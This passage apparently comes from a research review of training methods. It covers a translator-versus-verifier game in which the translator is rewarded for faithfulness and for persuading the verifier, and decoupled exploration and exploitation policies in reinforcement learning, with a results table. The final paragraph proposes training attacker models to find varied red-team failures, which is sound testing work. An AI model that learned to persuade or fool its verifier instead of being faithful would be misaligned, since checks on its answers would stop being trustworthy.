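This has the same form as the products with a floor described earlier. A failed attack (r = 0) gets no style reward, so style cannot affect the update when every attack fails.

### Taking turns

Many adversarial games already train in stages because the players take turns learning. Kim and Lee keep the original game's alternating rounds and limit each translator phase to eight passes through the data. Fixing the opponent during each phase keeps the meaning of the reward stable, but a single reward still covers both of the translator's objectives, faithfulness and persuasion.

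Turn-taking can also leave a model training against an outdated opponent. The translator may learn tricks that work only on the current verifier, and the next verifier may learn to detect only those tricks. Kim and Lee therefore keep the output of every earlier round and give round i a weight proportional to 2^i. After round 3, the verifier's data comes 53% from that round, 27% from round 2, 13% from round 1 and 7% from the untrained translator. Restarting both models each round, as in the original game, removes bad habits, but the models must also relearn everything useful.

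Shorter turns would keep the opponents more current but make the reward less stable. Kim and Lee did not compare turns of different lengths, so their results don't show which length best balances the two.

### One policy to explore and another to perform

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) trains two policies side by side. The exploration policy receives the task reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and collects all the data. The exploitation policy learns from the same data but receives only the task reward, so the bonus affects it only through the data.

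Because another policy chose the actions, the algorithm has to correct for the difference. One version weights each action by

ρ = π_e(a | s) / π_β(a | s)

where π_e and π_β are the probabilities that the exploitation and exploration policies give to action a in state s. If the exploitation policy would choose an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy only 1% of the time, that action counts 90 times as much as usual. A few such actions can make training unstable.

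The experiments used two simple tasks. In DeepSea, the agent crosses a grid to a distant goal, so exploring also helps it earn the reward. In Hallway, the agent has to find a goal and stay there, which conflicts with a bonus for going somewhere new. The table compares using one policy with using two. Both setups use the same learning algorithm and a bonus based on how often the agent has visited each state. The scores are averages over all of training.

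| Task | One policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 × 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepSea, 20 × 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, goal at 20, no cells beyond | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, goal at 20, 20 cells beyond | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, goal at 30, no cells beyond | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, goal at 30, 30 cells beyond | −0.06 | 0.22 |

Separation helped in three of the four hallways and hurt in both grids. This fits the idea that separation is most useful when the bonus conflicts with the task, though the pattern is not reliable. With a bonus based on prediction errors, the single policy did much better in the hallway with the goal at 30 and no cells beyond it, scoring 1.16 against 0.52 with separation.

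Two of the three versions with separate policies were also less sensitive to the bonus's weight in a small DeepSea grid, where they did nearly as well as possible for almost every weight from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway, every method was still sensitive to the weight.

Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the failures arose because the exploration and exploitation policies diverged, so the exploitation policy had to learn from behaviour unlike its own. Penalising the difference between the two policies made the results steadier. But the penalty also partly undoes the separation, because the bonus still influences the exploitation policy by shaping the exploration policy it has to stay close to.

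A red team could use the same arrangement by training one attacker with a diversity bonus, then training a second on the first one's attacks and rewarding it only for success. The second attacker might still narrow to a few tactics, so a team that wants varied failures might do better to train only the first and collect its successful attacks. Unlike an exploration policy, which needs computing power only during training, a translator has to run every time someone wants a checkable answer.
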